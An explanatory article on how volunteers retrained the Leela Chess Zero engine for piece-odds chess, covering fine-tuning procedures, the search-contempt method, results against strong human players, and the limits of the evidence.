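Too much search can weaken Leela's play at odds. With contempt, Leela evaluates positions as if the opponent were weaker, but its search still looks for that opponent's best replies. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) tested Leela's ordinary search at queen odds against a fixed opponent. It scored 23.4% with 100 positions per move and 35.3% with 800, but only 25.4% with 20,000. Joshi attributes the decline to play at odds becoming more like a strong engine's play in a normal game when there is enough search. The test came after the first networks trained specially for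 odds, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary networks, but the mismatch between the strong replies in the search and the weaker actual opponent is the same.

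## Retraining Leela for piece odds against humans

Contempt adjusts Leela's evaluations but not its policy's move preferences. In 2024, volunteers around the Leela project began to change those preferences too, by training networks on odds games. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs most of the resulting bots on his home computers. He writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the new networks were much stronger than an ordinary network with contempt. By December 2025 the bots had played over a million games on Lichess, about 700,000 of them at queen odds.

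### How the volunteers train an odds network

Kaufman and Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the training games, describe the procedure in that thread:

1. Take a strong Leela network.
2. Have it, or another Leela network, play a piece down against a network that imitates human players.
3. Keep the colours the same in every game.
4. Generate between 100,000 and 500,000 games and fine-tune the starting network on them.
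5. Test the result, mainly against human-like networks of suitable strength.

Starting from an existing network keeps the number of training games manageable. Kaufman estimates that training from scratch would take millions of games, though it might eventually produce a stronger network. Most of what a network learns from ordinary chess, such as how pieces attack and defend, still applies when a piece is missing. Training on ordinary Hex gave networks a similar head start in misère Hex.

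The network probably learns more from game results when its opponent plays like a human. If two equally strong Leela networks played each other and one started without a queen, that one would lose almost every time, whatever moves it played. A human-like opponent makes mistakes, so some moves win more often than others and the network can learn which. For this opponent, the volunteers first used networks such as Maia 1900 and Maia 2200, and later trained their own.

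Marcogio9 (2024) explains in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that the earlier bot, using contempt, played the side giving odds in the training games for the first knight-odds network. Contempt steered those games towards complications, so the new network could learn to prefer complicated positions without it. In December 2024, Leela Chess Zero reported that the bots no longer had to rely on contempt and needed to search fewer positions to find reasonable moves. A short search depends heavily on the policy, so this suggests that retraining changed the policy. There seem to be no published results for an odds network playing without search.

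The colours stay fixed because one network supplies moves for both players during the search. If the colours alternated, White would sometimes be an engine playing a piece down and sometimes a human playing a piece up, and the board would not show which once the material was level again. With fixed colours, the network learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other. Mcgowan explains that the search can then look for moves that humans are likely to miss. Colour therefore serves the same purpose as the KataGo input that indicates which side searches more.

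A new network that does well against human-like networks might be exploiting quirks that real people don't share, so games on Lichess provide a check. In December 2025, the queen-odds bot switched to a network based on BT4, which is larger than the T3 network behind its predecessor. Kaufman measured a gain of about 50 Elo against bots, and early games against humans seemed to confirm it. A regular opponent who had won about 20% of his 1,400 games replied that he hadn't noticed. But a gain of 50 Elo would lower a player's expected score only from 20% to about 16%, so his impression isn't evidence against the measurement.

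### Freezing the opponent's replies

Because a long search finds strong replies that people would miss, the bots with ordinary search played best with only about 800 positions per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Joshi introduced search-contempt, which the bots have used since late February 2025, to make longer searches useful again. It works as follows:

1. On Leela's turns, the search uses its normal rule for choosing which move to visit.
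2. On the opponent's turns, it uses the same rule until the position has received a set number of visits.
3. It then stores the share of visits that each reply has received.
4. On later visits, it picks the opponent's replies at random in those proportions, however well or badly they turn out.

Suppose Leela can set a trap, and the limit is 40 visits. In those visits, the search tries a natural capture 24 times, a retreat 12 times and the only good defence 4 times. On Leela's scale from −1 to 1, further search values the position at 0.6 after the capture, −0.2 after the retreat and −0.9 after the defence. An ordinary search would send more and more visits to the defence, so the trap's value would approach −0.9. With frozen shares the value is

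0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.21

If the best safe move is worth −0.5, an ordinary search chooses that move and search-contempt chooses the trap. Leela's moves can keep improving while the simulated opponent keeps making the same mistakes.

The retrained network suits this method well because its policy for the human side predicts human moves, and those predictions guide the visits that the search later freezes. The visit limit sets the simulated opponent's strength. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, says that the queen-odds bot used a limit of 40 visits, which was estimated to match the level of a fair opponent at those odds.

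In Joshi's queen-odds test against a fixed opponent, ordinary search peaked at a 35.3% win rate with 800 positions per move. Search-contempt won 36.8% with 100 positions, 57.8% with 800 and 81.7% with 20,000. If draws count as half a win, search-contempt's gain over ordinary search's peak is about 160 Elo with 800 positions and about 370 with 20,000.

Joshi puts the gain against humans online at around 150 Elo. This figure is a better guide to the bots' strength than results against a fixed program, which may keep falling for the same traps, whereas people vary and can learn to avoid them. The paper doesn't name the fixed opponent or give the number of games, so the exact percentages are hard to assess.

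Search-contempt can also choose moves that lose against good play. In an example from Joshi's ordinary chess games, a rook move keeps the position level. With a limit of five visits, the search chooses a pawn advance instead, because the network rates the resulting position at 0.004, almost equal. A proper search rates it at −0.82, close to lost.

Kaufman suspects that the low limit also causes the one-move blunders a player noticed in the queen-odds bot. If the opponent's strong reply gets few or no visits before the shares are frozen, later visits rarely test it. According to Mcgowan, a newer version divides its visits between ordinary search, which prevents most of these blunders, and sampling replies according to the frozen shares. A growing fraction of visits goes to sampling as the search continues. A long search still eventually refutes the bot's tricks, and the bot stops trying them.

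### Matches against strong players

The table shows the main results. The time controls are the human's, in minutes for the whole game plus seconds per move.

| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses (83%) |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Blitz and rapid | 9.5–4.5 (68%) |
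| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 (44%) |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 (88%) |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses (68%) |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses (71%) |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 14–20 (41%) |

The match with grandmaster Lenderman was unofficial. Marcogio9 contrasts it with Komodo's losing record against grandmasters at the same odds. *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024) reports that the new bot also had 27 wins and 11 draws in blitz against three players from the world's top fifty. A reply adds four games by an account that probably belonged to one of the three, Anish Giri. The account won one and lost three.

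Benjamin, a former US champion aged 60, had an hour per game. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Leela always played White, alternated which knight it started without, and moved almost instantly because of a limit on the positions it could search. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, reports that Benjamin won the first two games after reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns. He then lost one game and drew the rest. The match took place a month before the bots adopted search-contempt.

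Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, also drew a bullet match at queen odds. He had White in eight of the fourteen games of the rook-odds match, so Leela had the further disadvantage of moving second in those games. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes the strictest test so far. The players competed at a chess club for prize money, with little chance to cheat. In the rook-odds games, Leela's opponents had an average rating of 2166, and its score against them corresponds to a rating of 2321. That estimate may be too low, because most of the players were young and probably improving faster than their ratings. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to twelve games running at once on one graphics card.

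Extra time helped the humans a great deal. In 3+2 blitz games since February 2025, the same bot had 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Even with 90 minutes, though, everyone who beat Leela at rook odds had a Lichess accuracy score of at least 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%.

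In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela started without its queen and the human without the queenside knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a positive score over 30 consecutive blitz games. Kaufman (2026) reports in *Queen for Knight challenge* that the best early entrant, the international master Kacper Drozdowski, scored 8 out of 30 in games without the extra second per move.

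Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move, and Xiong won the prize after more than 400 further games. The challenge ended when someone succeeded, so Xiong's score alone would understate the bot's strength. The bot performed at about 2860 on the Lichess blitz scale across all the games at 3+1. Kaufman expects it to rate several hundred points lower in long games.

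A challenge at two-knight odds began on 21 March 2026, but no result appears to have been published.

### Separating the network from everything else

The retrained bots are much stronger at piece odds than the ordinary networks were. In early 2024, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated its strength at queen odds at about 1800 in rapid. By spring 2025, according to Kaufman, a human playing Black needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even. Some of this difference comes from the faster time control, and the rest comes from several changes made at once.

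The closest thing to a before-and-after test of the network is a pair of knight-odds matches. The ordinary network with contempt scored 30% against David Navara, and the retrained one scored 68% against Liang, whose rating was similar. By the Elo formula, that is an improvement of almost 280 points. But both matches were short, the time controls differed, and Navara had prepared thoroughly. The 50 Elo figure for the BT4 queen-odds network is more reliable, but it compares two retrained networks, so it doesn't measure the effect of retraining itself.

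Joshi's comparison isolates the effect of the search better, and rook odds provide supporting evidence. The bot in Jerusalem used a year-old network that newer ones had failed to beat. The Leela Chess Zero volunteers describe progress with the rook-odds network as flat and progress with the search as large and rapid. One change to the search lets the bot examine more positions once its own position is no longer objectively lost. The volunteers have published no separate Elo figures for this change or for the later versions of search-contempt.

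The opening book also contributes an unknown amount to the bots' results. A book is a stored list of moves that the bot plays without consulting the network, and Kaufman updates it for each handicap. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, observes that advancing the e-pawn two squares works well when the kingside knight is missing but less well without the queenside knight. This is probably because the queenside knight normally defends that pawn from c3. If so, the book replaces an opening move that the handicap has weakened, whether or not the network would have chosen that move. The results therefore don't show what the network would play in the first few moves.

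Hardware matters only if it lets the bot search more positions. When the number of positions is capped, as in Benjamin's match, a faster graphics card makes the bot move sooner but doesn't change its moves. Kaufman upgraded the card between Nakamura's knight-odds and rook-odds matches, and thinks the upgrade probably helped only modestly.

### Handicaps without their own network

Some odds bots use a network trained for a different handicap, which gives some idea of how far retraining transfers. In November 2024, all four bots used the network trained on knight-odds games. The Leela Chess Zero project reported that this network also improved play at larger handicaps, especially with several pieces missing, but gave no match scores.

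The queen-for-knight bot later used a network trained for rook odds, while the two-knight bot had its own network. The Leela Chess Zero project considers two knights a slightly larger handicap, but calls the results almost as impressive and credits the dedicated network. Individual results don't clearly favour either bot, though Drozdowski convincingly beat the two-knight bot in test games at 3+1, which he had failed to do against the queen-for-knight bot.

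Two-rook odds, which had no dedicated network as of December 2025, provide stronger evidence that transfer has limits. Kaufman values a queen at about 8 and a rook at about 4, on a scale where the pawn in front of the king's bishop is worth 1. By these values, playing without two rooks should be about as large a handicap as playing without a queen, but Leela performs much better without the queen. He suggests that a network trained for two-rook odds might change this.

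The comparison is flawed because Kaufman based his piece values partly on the bots' results. A well-trained network at queen odds would therefore make the queen look less valuable. Two rooks may also be worth more than twice as much as one. A cleaner test would have the ordinary, borrowed and dedicated networks all play at the same handicap, with the same search and no opening book, against the same human-like opponents.

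One network plays knight odds from both the standard starting position and the shuffled ones used in Fischer Random. Kaufman estimates that humans need about 100 Elo more to break even in Fischer Random than in standard chess. Humans also lose their knowledge of openings there, so the difference doesn't show that the network plays better.

### New assumptions

Retraining replaced the assumption of an equal opponent with several others, including that the stronger player is White. According to Leela Chess Zero, to give odds as Black, the bots need a modified program that swaps the colours whenever the network evaluates a position. Without the swap, the network would probably suggest human-like moves for Leela and strong odds play for the human.

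The swap doesn't recreate the training conditions exactly, because the side giving odds now moves second. In spring 2025, humans needed a rating of 2767 to break even with the queen-odds bot when it was White but only 2607 when it was Black. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that colour normally makes a difference of about 100 Elo in odds chess. The other 60 could come from training for one colour, but the figures are too rough to be sure.

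The bots also assume an opponent who can score 50% at the given handicap. Suppose the actual opponent is 200 Elo weaker than assumed, and the opening sets Leela back by the equivalent of 70 Elo. The bot then estimates its expected score at 40%, so by its estimate a draw by repetition gains 10 percentage points. Its real expected score against this opponent is 68%, so the draw loses 18 points.

Leela Chess Zero reports that weaker players accept these early repetitions while stronger ones play on, and says this is why Leela performed better against stronger opposition in Jerusalem. The published Jerusalem scores don't fit this explanation well. Against titled players, Leela drew 5 of 17 games at rook odds and performed at 2417. It drew only 3 of the other 14 games, and its performance in them works out at roughly 2210. Counting those 3 draws as wins would raise that only to about 2330. With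 so few games, the difference could easily be chance, and underrated juniors may account for part of it.

The same assumption can make Leela avoid a draw. Late in the match against Benjamin, it could have forced one by perpetual check but played a weaker move instead. Its estimated score against the assumed opponent may still have been above 50%, which is a simpler explanation than VnExpress's suggestion that Leela seemed to know it had to win.

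Finally, the network and the search both rely on human mistakes. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a player's blog post on Lichess, shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange and choosing strange pawn structures that few people have experience with. A player of Leela's own strength would probably punish the retreat.

A deep search would score such moves as errors, so a tester would have to judge them by their results against human-like networks not used in training. Games against real players at several time controls would then show whether people make the same mistakes when they have longer to think.
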